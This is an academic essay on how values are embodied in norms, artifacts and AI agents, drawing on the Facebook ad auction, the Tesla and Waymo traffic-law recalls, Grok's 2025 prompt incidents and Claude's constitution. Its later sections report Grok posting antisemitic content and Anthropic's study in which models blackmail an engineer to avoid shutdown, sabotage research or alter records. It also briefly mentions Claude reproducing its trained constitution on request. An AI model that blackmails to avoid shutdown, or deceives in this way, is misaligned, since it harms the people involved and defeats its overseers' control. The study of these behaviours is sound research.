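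Much of the dispute comes from different definitions of "value". Van de Poel rejects the definition that Johnson and Verdicchio use, because people can care about worthless things and fail to care about valuable ones. When he says that a dike embodies safety, he means that its design gives people a reason to want it, which doesn't require the dike to contain an abstract idea. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that values and code are different kinds of thing, but this is no objection to van de Poel's claim.

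Johnson and Verdicchio's best case against van de Poel is the Iron Dome, Israel's anti-missile system. Suppose it stops every rocket until Hamas invents a tactic that gets past it, and its code stays the same throughout. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the value of defending Israeli lives has now been disembedded, and whether Hamas did it. If the tactic is a rare exception, van de Poel can answer that the system still embodies the value but does not realize it, like a speed bump on a racing track. If the tactic becomes normal, he has more difficulty, because the system no longer protects people under normal circumstances and so no longer embodies the value. But van de Poel speaks of disembodying when an agent adapts itself or an AI system evolves, and here only the attackers changed.

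The charge of unclarity is fairer about individual parts. Van de Poel asks of each kind of part whether it embodies values, which suggests that the answer depends on that part. Yet whether a norm serves a value depends on everything around it. If shops stopped paying more to advertise to young women, the auction rule would start to give both sexes equal access to job ads, even though nobody had changed it. The rule still would not embody equal access, because nobody designed it for that.

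By his definitions, no part of the advertising system embodies inequality, since nobody designed any part to keep job ads from women. The system does not embody equal access either. The website chose its settings to reach both sexes, but the settings did not reach them equally, much as the badly designed pacemaker fails to save lives. To prevent discrimination, Facebook bans job ads aimed at one sex, and the ban does stop employers from excluding women. But when Lambrecht and Tucker tried to target the ad by sex to balance the numbers themselves, Facebook rejected it under the same ban.

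The objection is right only that the unequal result comes from how the parts interact, rather than from any single part. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) make the same point about values in general in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They draw on systems engineering research that treats safety as an emergent property, one that arises from interactions among components. Engineers control such a property by constraining how the components behave and interact.

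An outcome can arise from a whole system and still be fixable in one place. In the invented auction, a code change that adds 3 cents to some of the job site's bids closes the gap, although Johnson and Verdicchio conclude that redesign has to involve much more than recoding. Lambrecht and Tucker similarly propose letting advertisers choose to have an ad distributed equally across groups.

Somebody would still have to decide what "equally" means. Women were 59% of Facebook's active users but held 44% of its profiles, so a proportional split would favour women by one count and men by the other. Somebody would also have to pay for the more expensive views. Johnson and Verdicchio are right that programmers alone should not settle these questions.

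### Dropping the designers' intentions

Van de Poel can deny that the advertising system embodies inequality only because he requires designers to have intended the value. Other writers do not require this. Koenig and Rone (2026) say in *From tech wars to tech culture wars?* that AI systems often incorporate values unintentionally, at different stages of their life cycle.

Klenk, who wants to drop the requirement, argues that people usually can't find out what designers intended. A designer may have chosen wood because it was cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and people can't tell which from the finished object. Klenk also objects that if the original intentions fix an artifact's value, the value can never change, even though people keep finding new uses for things, such as playing religious sermons on portable cassette players.

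Van de Poel can explain the cassette player because he counts some users as designers. A user who works out a new use for an object has redesigned it if they tell other people about the use, but not if they keep it private. The object's physical structure can stay the same. The problem of finding out about intentions is harder to solve, especially when companies keep their software secret.

Klenk replaces intentions with affordances, a term from psychology for what an object enables someone to do. A chair affords sitting, even if nobody sits on it. In Klenk's account, an artifact embodies a positive value if it gives certain people, in certain conditions, an ability that there is reason to welcome, and a negative value if there is reason to oppose that ability. An assault rifle embodies a negative value because it makes killing easy, whatever its makers wanted. Johnson and Verdicchio object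 that affordances cannot be in the artifact, since a knife affords cutting only in relation to a person who can use it. Klenk accepts that affordances depend on the user but still regards them as objective properties of the artifact.

Van de Poel worries that artifacts would then embody too many values. The worry also applies to a spoon, since one could in principle kill somebody with it over many years. Klenk proposes asking how many people would be able to do this, how likely they would be to succeed if they tried, and how normal the circumstances are. The answers rule out the spoon, but they don't obviously rule out van de Poel's bread knife, because many people in an ordinary kitchen could kill with one if they tried.

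*Artifacts and affordances* (Tollon, 2021) extends Klenk's account in two ways. Affordances can be more or less meaningful to a person, as when the same forest path is a way out for one walker and the way home for another. They also differ in force, which is how strongly an object invites an action. Force handles the bread knife case better than Klenk's questions do, because a bread knife invites slicing much more than stabbing. But if force helps determine which values an artifact embodies, those values depend partly on the psychology of its users. Tollon accepts this and concludes that design alone does not determine an artifact's values.

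Force also helps with van de Poel's example of a recommender system that creates filter bubbles. Tollon mentions recommender systems that suggest problematic content, and thinks force could explain why they make some actions more likely. Van de Poel's verdict that such a system merely fails to embody respect and truth seems too weak, because a thermostat also fails to embody truth without misleading anyone. The duty he places on designers to redesign harmful systems partly makes up for this. By the same reasoning, Facebook would have had to design for equal access once it knew about the gap.

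Neither affordance account fits the advertising auction well. Klenk is concerned with what people can do if they try, but the auction can keep women from seeing a job ad without anyone trying to. Tollon's force works through what people perceive, and a woman who never sees the ad has nothing to respond to. One could say that the system enables more men than women to learn about STEM careers, but then the problem is the unequal distribution of that ability, not the ability itself.

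Another option would be to ask what a thing regularly brings about in ordinary use, whether or not anyone intends it. This is the difference between the recommender system and the bread knife. By that standard, the advertising system would embody inequality but the auction rule alone would not, because in the invented example the rule gives men and women equal access when the shop bids the same amount for both.

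## Automated cars: turning traffic law into rules for machines

Legislators wrote traffic law for people, so somebody has to translate it before an automated car can follow it, unlike the rules in TCAS and Facebook's auction, which engineers wrote for machines from the start. Vehicle regulations used to avoid this step because they set requirements for the equipment, such as how bright a brake light had to be, and left it to the driver to brake when the law required it. The manufacturer of an automated car has to make sure both that the brake light is bright enough and that the car brakes when the law requires it.

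Leenes and Lucivero (2014), in *Laws on Robots, Laws by Robots, Laws in Robots*, distinguish regulation on, by and in robots. A statute that makes manufacturers repair dangerous cars is a law on robots, which people have to obey. A car that won't start until the driver fastens her seat belt is regulation by robots, because the machine influences what a person does. Code that makes a car stop at a red light is a law in a robot, or what van de Poel calls a technical norm. Leenes and Lucivero argue that because robots act on their own, designers and regulators have to ask how to make that behaviour lawful. They use automated cars to explore one option, which is to build the rules into the design.

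Van de Poel cites their article to support his point that a machine needs room for interpretation to follow the law. In *On Making Autonomous Vehicles Respect Traffic Law*, Prakken examines Dutch traffic law for features that are traditionally hard to program: exceptions, vague terms, and questions that require common sense. For example, drivers may not cross a solid line in the middle of the road, but it is unclear whether this ban applies when a broken-down lorry blocks the lane.

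One way to handle exceptions is to write more rules. A chapter in *Autonomes Fahren*, a 2015 collection on automated driving, considers a rule that a car must obey traffic law except where this conflicts with higher rules that protect human life. But it then questions whether traffic laws are strict constraints at all, even though stopping at a stop sign looks like one. An engineer who shares this doubt could assign a penalty to each breach and have the software weigh it against other penalties, such as one for delay.

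### Tesla's rolling stop

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to owners who were trying out its Full Self-Driving software, which drives the car while a human supervises. The update let cars roll through some stop signs. Tesla later described the feature in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), a filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American regulator of vehicle safety. A car would enter the intersection without stopping, at up to 5.6 miles per hour (9 km/h), only if all of these conditions held:

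1. The feature was on in the car's settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. The car was travelling below 5.6 mph.
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

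If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop. Several people complained to NHTSA on Twitter, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls 54000 Cars With FSD Beta for Rolling Through Stop Signs*. NHTSA met Tesla twice in January 2022, and Tesla then recalled 53,822 cars, though it knew of no crashes or injuries. Tesla disabled the feature with another update, so owners did not have to bring their cars in.

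Most American states require a full stop at a stop sign, but slowing down and rolling through is a familiar habit. In the ADICO grammar, the law, the habit and Tesla's code look like this:

| | State law | Drivers' habit | Tesla's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Attributes** | drivers | drivers | cars with the feature on |
| **Deontic** | must | | may |
| **Aim** | stop completely | slow down and roll through | roll through at up to 5.6 mph |
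| **Conditions** | at a stop sign | at a stop sign, when nobody seems to be coming | at an all-way stop, if the other six conditions hold |
| **Or else** | or pay a fine | | |

Tesla's engineers copied the habit, with checks for cars, pedestrians and visibility that roughly match what a driver looks for before she rolls through. But turning the habit into code also changed it. A driver in a hurry may roll through at 10 mph on a fast road, which the code did not allow. She may also stop because a ball has just bounced into the street, which none of the seven conditions covers.

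The law requires a full stop for safety. Stopping gives a driver time to look, lets other people at the intersection predict what she will do, and is easy for a police officer to check. Drivers roll through stops for convenience. Tesla gave no purpose for the feature in its filing, but convenience is the obvious one, with safety as a limit on it. The check for pedestrians made the cars less dangerous than they would have been if they had rolled through without it. But without the feature, they would have stopped every time, which Tesla treats as the safer option in its filing.

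With the rolling stop, Tesla added an exception that legislators had not made, and it did so for thousands of cars at once. This does not seem to be a sensible interpretation of the law, of the kind for which Leenes and Lucivero want to leave room, because nobody doubts what "stop" means. One could argue in Tesla's defense that the full stop exists because people need time to look left and right, while a car with cameras on all sides does not. But that argument depends on the software detecting everyone who matters, which other people at the intersection cannot check.

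The rule lost its "or else" when it was translated into code. A driver who follows the habit still risks the legal fine. The code had no sanction and needed none, because a car that didn't meet a condition stopped. If the police had caught a Tesla rolling through, they would presumably have fined the person supervising it, even though the software had made the decision. The recall ended the practice. It is a law on robots, and it puts pressure on the manufacturer.

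The repair was very simple. Tesla switched off one feature and left the rest of the driving software, the law and the drivers unchanged. The norm was separate from the agent, and van de Poel's advice to put values in norms works best when that is the case.

### Waymo and the school buses

When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Texas law requires drivers to stop and stay stopped while the signals are on. In autumn 2025, several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove past school buses in Austin and Atlanta that had their signals on.

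Waymo gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included features that keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. In August 2025 Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

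According to this account, the cars had one norm for staying behind a school bus while it was signaling and another for not obstructing buses. Each serves a reasonable value, and together they hadn't caused this trouble until a different component changed. The cars' technical norms contradicted each other, much as the Überlingen crews' institutions did. A human driver hardly notices the conflict, because she knows that a bus with its stop arm out isn't about to move.

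The change does not fit van de Poel's definition of disembodying a value, because Waymo's engineers changed the cars rather than the cars adapting themselves. This kind of prediction software is usually learned, but the learning happens before release, and every car gets the same version. The case is closer to a bad redesign than to an agent that drifts from its values while in use.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October and installed a fix in all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for the bus. Waymo filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. By then it knew of 12 citations that it attributed to the fault, and of no collisions.

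The violations continued, and School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 in Austin by mid-January 2026, including one two days before the school district's statement of 14 January. Koopman, an engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for about 30 years, disputes Waymo's explanation. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, he points out that in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down, so it cannot have stopped and then revised its assessment of the bus. Waymo's account covers only cars that were "stopped or stopping", so it may be true of those and still leave out other causes.

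### A rule that depended on a remote worker

The case of 12 January has a different cause, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents. A Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. The software then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five vehicles with human drivers passed the same bus.

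The norm may have been sound. In ADICO terms, the problem was with the conditions. A rule about school buses with active signals is useless unless something establishes that the signals are active, and here the software left that to a human assistant, who got it wrong. Rewriting the rule would not have helped. Waymo could have trained the assistants better (a change to an institution), improved their view of the scene (a change to an artifact), or programmed the cars to stay stopped whenever the assistant's answer conflicted with the camera data (a change to a technical norm).

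NHTSA's investigation allows for such causes. In a letter to Waymo, the agency defined the system under investigation as the software, hardware, data and any related systems "on or off the vehicle" that contribute to the driving. It is still unclear whether this definition includes the assistant, who is plainly part of the system on the Delft model.

### Who feels the fine

Cameras on Austin's school buses film violations, and the school district reports them to the police. According to a police official whom Koopman quotes, about 98% of the people who received a violation in the first semester did not receive a second. The sanction seems to deter people, though some of them may not have encountered another school bus.

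A $300 fine can change how a Waymo car drives only if managers at the company care about the fine or the publicity and tell engineers to change the software. This process is slow. Eight weeks passed between the first known incident, on 22 September, and the end of the November update. But a successful correction reaches every car, including those that have never passed a bus illegally.

Koopman also compares violation rates. He divides Austin's 24 violations by a Waymo fleet of about 200 cars and gets 12%, compared with roughly 1% for human drivers. This exaggerates the difference, because a taxi that drives all day meets far more school buses than a private car. Violations per bus encountered would be a fairer measure. Waymo said its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school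 bus passing* (2025). The later violations don't refute that claim, but they make it harder to accept on the company's word.

Another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin on 25 March 2026, according to Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin school bus*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA opened the inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

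Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo's claim and NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents it counted came after the fix can both be true if the later incidents fell mostly between November and March. NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential and has not concluded that the fix failed.

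### When no line of code states the rule

In both recalls, the companies could name the feature that caused the problem. This is difficult when engineers train a driving system end to end, with one neural network that turns camera images into a path or into steering and braking. The network usually learns by imitating recordings of human drivers. It does not take the traffic code as input, as a language model can take written instructions, and no line of code makes it stop at a stop sign.

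Tesla moved in this direction with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which it released widely to customers in early 2024. The company announced that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for driving on city streets. Wayve, a London company, has built its driving software around end-to-end learning since its early years. Koopman speculates that Waymo's trouble with school buses followed a similar change, but he has no direct evidence. Waymo's own account describes one feature ranked above another, which suggests that at least some of its rules were still separate in 2025.

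Imitation affects which institution the cars follow, because recordings show what drivers do, not what the law requires. If most drivers in the clips roll through stop signs and the engineers don't intervene, the network will learn to roll through them too. The engineers would then have copied the habit without choosing a threshold of 5.6 mph. By van de Poel's definitions, the cars would not embody convenience, because nobody designed them for it, even if they behaved just like the Teslas of 2020. Engineers who know about the habit and use the clips anyway are harder to excuse.

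Engineers can repair such a network by removing the clips in which drivers roll through stop signs, adding clips of full stops, or penalising rolling during training. They then have to retrain the network and test it at yield signs and in parking lots as well as at stop signs, because the same weights control its behaviour in all these places. A car that has learned to be more careful at one kind of intersection may start to hesitate at others. Koopman had predicted for some time that end-to-end learning would do well in ordinary traffic but be hard to control when engineers tried to fix rare cases.

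Other systems keep an explicit check. A learned component may propose a path, but hand-written code rejects the path if it breaks a rule. Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems, published a set of such rules in 2017 under the name Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. One of them gives the smallest safe distance to the car in front:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and w the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes time ρ to respond, might accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or more. The car in front might brake at up to B. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second, ρ is half a second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The distance is then about 40 metres. If the engineers assume that the car behind will brake at 6 or more instead of 4, the distance falls to about 22 metres.

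Traffic codes commonly require drivers to keep a reasonable or safe distance, and leave them to judge what that means on a wet road or behind a motorcycle. When engineers express the rule as a formula, they do much of this interpreting in advance by choosing its numbers. Retraining the network cannot change those numbers, so the norm stays separate from the agent even though most of the agent is learned.

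However, the separation is incomplete, because checking a rule requires facts. For the distance rule, these are positions and speeds, which sensors measure fairly directly. For a rule about school buses, they include whether lights are flashing, which software usually learns to recognise from examples. In a statement to an Austin television station, which Koopman reproduces, Waymo said it had worked with the school district to collect data on light patterns. Such data can improve how the software recognises an active signal without changing the rule about what to do next.

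What an engineer changes therefore depends on where the rule is:

| Where the rule is | What the engineer changes | What else may change |
|---|---|---|
| A separate feature, as in Tesla's rolling stop | switches the feature off | very little |
| Several features with an order of priority, as in Waymo's recall | the order | behaviour wherever those features conflict |
| A hand-written check on a learned driver | the check, its numbers, or the recognition it relies on | how often the car brakes or waits |
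| The weights of one network | the training examples or penalties, then retrains | possibly any of the car's behaviour |

A company can also restrict where and when its cars drive instead of changing the driving software. In 2026, after finding that its cars might enter flooded roads, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA. When its cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, Waymo restricted freeway driving, according to another NHTSA notice. Austin's school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road in the mornings and afternoons when school buses were running, but Waymo had refused.

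Such a limit is a technical norm if software enforces it by declining trips, and it works even when the driver is a single network that nobody can separate into parts. But keeping a car off a street at eight in the morning does not teach the car how to behave beside a bus, and the limit also denies service to passengers who would never have encountered one.

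## Grok's instructions and Claude's constitution: rules that a language model reads

Before an automated car can follow traffic law, engineers have to turn the law into code or train the car on recordings of people who obey it. But a company that runs a chatbot can give it a rule written in ordinary English. Chatbots are therefore a good test of van de Poel's claim that machines cannot directly perceive or follow institutions, so people have to translate them into technical norms first.

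Two companies have disclosed enough about their rules for such a test. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, runs the chatbot Grok on the social network X and gives it written instructions, which changed several times in 2025. Anthropic trains its model Claude on a long document that it calls a constitution.

### Weights and system prompts

A language model continues text. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it continues whatever text it receives. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each step it calculates

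P(next token | s, c; θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, c for the conversation so far, and s for the system prompt, a set of standing instructions. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to c, and repeats the calculation until the reply ends. The Verge's *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* explains that developers put the system prompt ahead of a user's messages to direct the replies. In May 2025, xAI and Anthropic were among the few major companies that had published their system prompts.

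A company can change a chatbot's behaviour by changing either s or θ. Changing θ requires more training, which is slow and expensive, while changing s only requires editing a text file. Lucas Hansen, a programmer and co-founder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Fortune (2025) that a new system prompt can alter a model's behaviour quickly without a full update.

The two are not independent, however. In the formula, s is just more text in front of the conversation. The model treats it as instructions only because developers trained it to, and a model with different weights may respond differently to the same words.

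### What changed in Grok

People on X can tag Grok in a post to ask it a question, and it replies in public. It went wrong in public at least four times in 2025:

| When | What changed | What Grok did | What xAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | the system prompt | avoided naming Musk in answers about who spreads misinformation | blamed an unauthorized change |
| 14 May | the system prompt | brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies | restored the old prompt and published its prompts |
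| 7–8 July | a code change added old instructions | praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" | switched the bot off and deleted the added instructions |
| mid-July | a new model, Grok 4 | searched the web for its surname and for Musk's opinions | edited the prompt |

In the simplest case, in May, someone at xAI changed Grok's prompt to direct it to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok followed the instruction even when the topic was irrelevant. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that when a user asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary, Grok replied with an explanation of the supposed white genocide. xAI said that the change violated its policies, and The Decoder (2025) reports that the company restored the previous prompt. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*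 reports that xAI also promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without a review.

The July case is harder to explain, because two sets of instructions changed within a few days. Over the weekend of 5 and 6 July, xAI made the first set of changes, which was public. It told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they are well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted stereotypes about Jews, named Hitler as the person best suited to deal with them, and wrote violent rape stories at users' request, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI removed the line about politically incorrect claims the same day. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, at first guessed that the two published lines caused the posts.

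A few days later, xAI (2025) blamed a second set of instructions. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had started adding old, discarded instructions to what Grok received. They stayed in force for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off on X at 3:13 p.m. the next day. xAI said it had run experiments to find the lines responsible, including ablations, which means removing parts to see what difference they make. It named three:

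1. Grok tells it like it is and is "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. Grok should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response.
3. Grok should reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat what the post contains.

According to xAI, these lines made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and match the tone of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech, when it should have refused or answered responsibly. xAI deleted the added instructions and simulated the threads that had triggered these replies to check that the problem was gone.

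Willison (2025) points out that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. Publishing its prompts had been xAI's main remedy after the May incident. If xAI's explanation is correct, anyone who relied on the published file in July would have blamed the wrong lines.

The timing weakly supports that explanation. The published lines had been in place since the weekend, but the worst posts came on Tuesday, after the code change. However, Fortune dates the published change to Monday, and both sets of instructions were in force when Grok made those posts. The ablations would be much better evidence, but xAI described only their result.

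### Whether the model stayed the same

xAI said that the cause was independent of the underlying language model, and that no other service using its models was affected. Nobody outside the company has confirmed this, but it fits what happened. Grok's behaviour changed within hours, and xAI stopped it by deleting text. xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on the night of 9 July, according to Willison, which was after the outburst.

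In the July incident, the instructions changed while the weights stayed fixed, and the behaviour changed with the instructions. This is close to a controlled experiment in which only one part of the system changes, so by the usual reasoning, the technical norms caused the change in behaviour.

Ian Bicking, a programmer whom Willison quotes, thinks this understates the model's role. He argues that a small edit to a system prompt can't push other companies' models into racism and Nazism, and that even if the edit triggered the behaviour in Grok, it could do so only because xAI had taken a looser approach to safety. Testing this would mean running the same instructions with a different model, which xAI didn't report doing. If Bicking is right about other models, the posts resulted from the combination of the instructions and Grok's weights.

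The wording of the lines supports him, since none of them mentions Jews, Hitler or race. "Reflect the tone of the post" is harmless when the post is a photograph of a dog. The bigotry came from the posts in the thread and from what the model had learned about continuing such posts. In TCAS, by contrast, the rule itself determines that one aircraft climbs if the other descends.

Some of Grok's instructions are hardly rules. The added instruction that Grok must not promise users any action is a norm in the ADICO grammar, because it has a "must not" and an aim. But another instruction in the set, "You are extremely skeptical", describes a character without prescribing any particular action, so the model has to infer what such a character would write.

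The New York Times measured how far instructions alone could shift Grok's answers, according to The Decoder. Grok had attributed more violent incidents since 2016 to the right than to the left, but after the changes of 6 July it attributed more to the left. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half of the test questions, but they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. If the Times tested whichever version was live, the later result may also reflect the release of Grok 4. The answers that still leaned left nevertheless suggest that a system prompt doesn't fully control what a trained model outputs.

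By van de Poel's definitions, Grok did not embody antisemitism in July, because nobody designed it for that. The added instructions may have embodied something like engagement, since the people who wrote them wanted lively replies and got them. Truthful and helpful answers, xAI's stated aim, remained an intended value, but for 16 hours the system was not conducive to it.

### Tay, and how a model with fixed weights adapts

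Commentators compared Grok with Tay, the Twitter chatbot that users had got to praise Hitler in March 2016. Microsoft apologised in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

Microsoft meant Tay to learn from the people who talked to it, and a group of users exploited this. The outcome was similar, but no employee rewrote Tay's instructions. Tay is therefore much closer to van de Poel's idea of disembodying a value, in which an agent's own adaptation stops it from serving a value it was built for. It is uncertain how close, because Tay made some of the offensive posts when users told it to repeat a sentence, and Microsoft never explained in detail how much of the rest reflected lasting learning.

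Users can't usually retrain a current language model by talking to it, but the other terms in the formula can change while θ stays the same:

| Route | What changes | Whom it affects | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | the conversation so far | people in that conversation | until the conversation ends |
| Memory | notes that software saves and later adds to the context | usually the same user, or the same agent on later tasks | until someone deletes them |
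| Search | the documents that the model finds | anyone who asks about the subject | as long as the documents are available |
| System prompt | the standing instructions | everyone | until staff change it |
| Retraining | the weights | everyone | until the next version |

An agent's memory can hold more than facts about a user. Bădică and colleagues describe agents that keep libraries of skills they have worked out, or records of past attempts that they consult before trying again. Such an agent can get better or worse at a task with no change in its weights.

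Only the first three routes let a system adapt without a decision by staff. When xAI edits a prompt or Anthropic trains a new version, people are redesigning the system, as Waymo's engineers did when they released new prediction software. But the July incident also involved some adaptation of the first kind. According to xAI, the added lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings users had already triggered in a thread. Grok thus adapted to users as Tay had, but only within each thread, and the adaptation ended when people stopped posting there.

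Search can make the effect last longer. After Grok 4 came out, some people asked for its surname. According to an xAI post that Willison reproduces, Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet, found the jokes about the July incident, and answered "MechaHitler". The earlier posts had become input to a new model with new weights. When asked for its opinion, Grok 4 also sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said and aligned its answer with that. xAI addressed both problems by editing the prompt again.

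Whether this makes Grok an artificial agent in the narrow sense depends on the level of abstraction, as it did with the thermostat. An engineer sees fixed weights, but a user who writes "answer only in rhyme from now on" sees the model's rule for replying change. The user's view also matters for safety, because even thorough testing by an engineer may not cover the text the model receives next month.

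### A constitution used as training material

Grok's instructions are present whenever Grok runs, while Anthropic uses its constitution mostly before Claude runs. The constitution describes the character and values that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Its highest priority is that Claude not undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it.

People outside Anthropic learned of Claude's constitution by accident. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) recounts that in late 2025 Richard Weiss got the new model Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long text about Claude's values. The text was not in the system prompt. The model had apparently learned it in training, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic soon confirmed that the company trained Claude on it. Anthropic published the full document in January 2026. It is more than 35,000 tokens long, over ten times the length of the published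 system prompt for Opus 4.5. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) excludes some models that Anthropic builds for specialised uses.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) explains how the text gets into training. Claude itself uses the constitution to produce several kinds of training data:

- documents that help a model learn and understand the constitution
- conversations in which the constitution might be relevant
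- responses that fit its values
- rankings of possible responses

Developers can then train later versions of Claude on this material. In supervised training, the model learns to imitate good examples. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Askell discusses the constitution's use in both kinds of training on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast about AI and law (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026).

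The constitution is also useful to people. Anthropic calls it the final authority on how the company wants Claude to behave, so any other training or instruction should be consistent with its letter and spirit. The company adds that publishing it lets people tell which of Claude's behaviours are intended. This partly answers Klenk's complaint that designers' intentions are usually impossible to find out, because the constitution records the intended values, although it cannot show that the model embodies them.

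### What the training experiments found

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested which kinds of training change a model's behaviour. It started with a fictional scenario in which models were known to misbehave. A model with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Models often tried to blackmail him. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's shorter version of the study, *Teaching Claude why*.

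The researchers think the cause was a gap in training. Until then, Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, without the tools that let a model send an email or run a program. When the model was given tools in an unfamiliar situation, it relied on what it had learned from the internet, where stories about threatened AIs usually end badly. A small experiment supports this explanation. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved noticeably more often in a scenario about sabotaging cancer research when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

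They then trained copies of Sonnet 4 on different data and measured how often each took the unethical option, averaged over three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Extra training data | Amount | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| An AI declines to misbehave in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, but the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
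| More of the same | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The second row is surprising because the rate hardly fell, even though every example showed an AI doing the right thing in a situation very like the test. To get the better examples in the third row, the researchers had a model write them with an added instruction in its system prompt. One version of the instruction was to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to work openly within society's rules. The researchers then deleted the instruction and trained on the answers alone.

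The advice data worked as well as the largest set of scenarios with about 1/28 as much text, even though the user faced the dilemma in these examples and the AI only gave advice. The model trained on it also did best overall on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Much depended on the last step in preparing the data, when Claude was given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote each answer. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

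In a further experiment that used the constitution more directly, the researchers took a model that had learned only to continue text and trained it on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. The stories were not about blackmail. After some ordinary conversational training, the model attempted blackmail in 19% of runs, compared with 65% for a model that had not been trained on the documents. In other runs, the benefit persisted after a round of reinforcement learning.

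These results are good evidence that a written account of values can change a model's behaviour in situations the account doesn't mention, but weaker evidence about Claude's values in general. Kutasov and colleagues worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic reports that every model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the original test, but Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on scenarios modelled on that test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios.

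In the experiments too, training on scenarios like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on that test, but not in separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without greatly reducing it in general. A later study by Anthropic found that leading models also misbehaved in other simulated jobs, for instance by altering records.

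### An institution, a technical norm or part of the agent

The constitution doesn't fit into one box of the five-part model, because people and machines use the same text in different ways:

| Where the text is | Whom or what it guides | Kind of part |
|---|---|---|
| On Anthropic's website and in its offices | staff who train Claude and write its instructions | institution |
| In the input of a model that writes or ranks training examples | that model, while it does so | technical norm |
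| In the weights after training, as far as the model has learned it | Claude, when people use it | part of the artificial agent |

As a document for staff, Claude's constitution is an ordinary institution and fits easily into ADICO. People who train Claude (attributes) must (deontic) keep their training and instructions consistent with the constitution (aim). Anthropic states no sanction, so this is a norm rather than a rule in Ostrom's sense. It resembles the ICAO specification for manufacturers on how TCAS units must coordinate.

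The second row is the most interesting for van de Poel's model because it shows a norm becoming part of an agent. While a model was writing the training examples, the instruction about society's rules was in its system prompt, where anyone could have deleted it. After training on those examples, the new model behaved better without the instruction, and the rule was now spread through its weights instead of being separate from the model.

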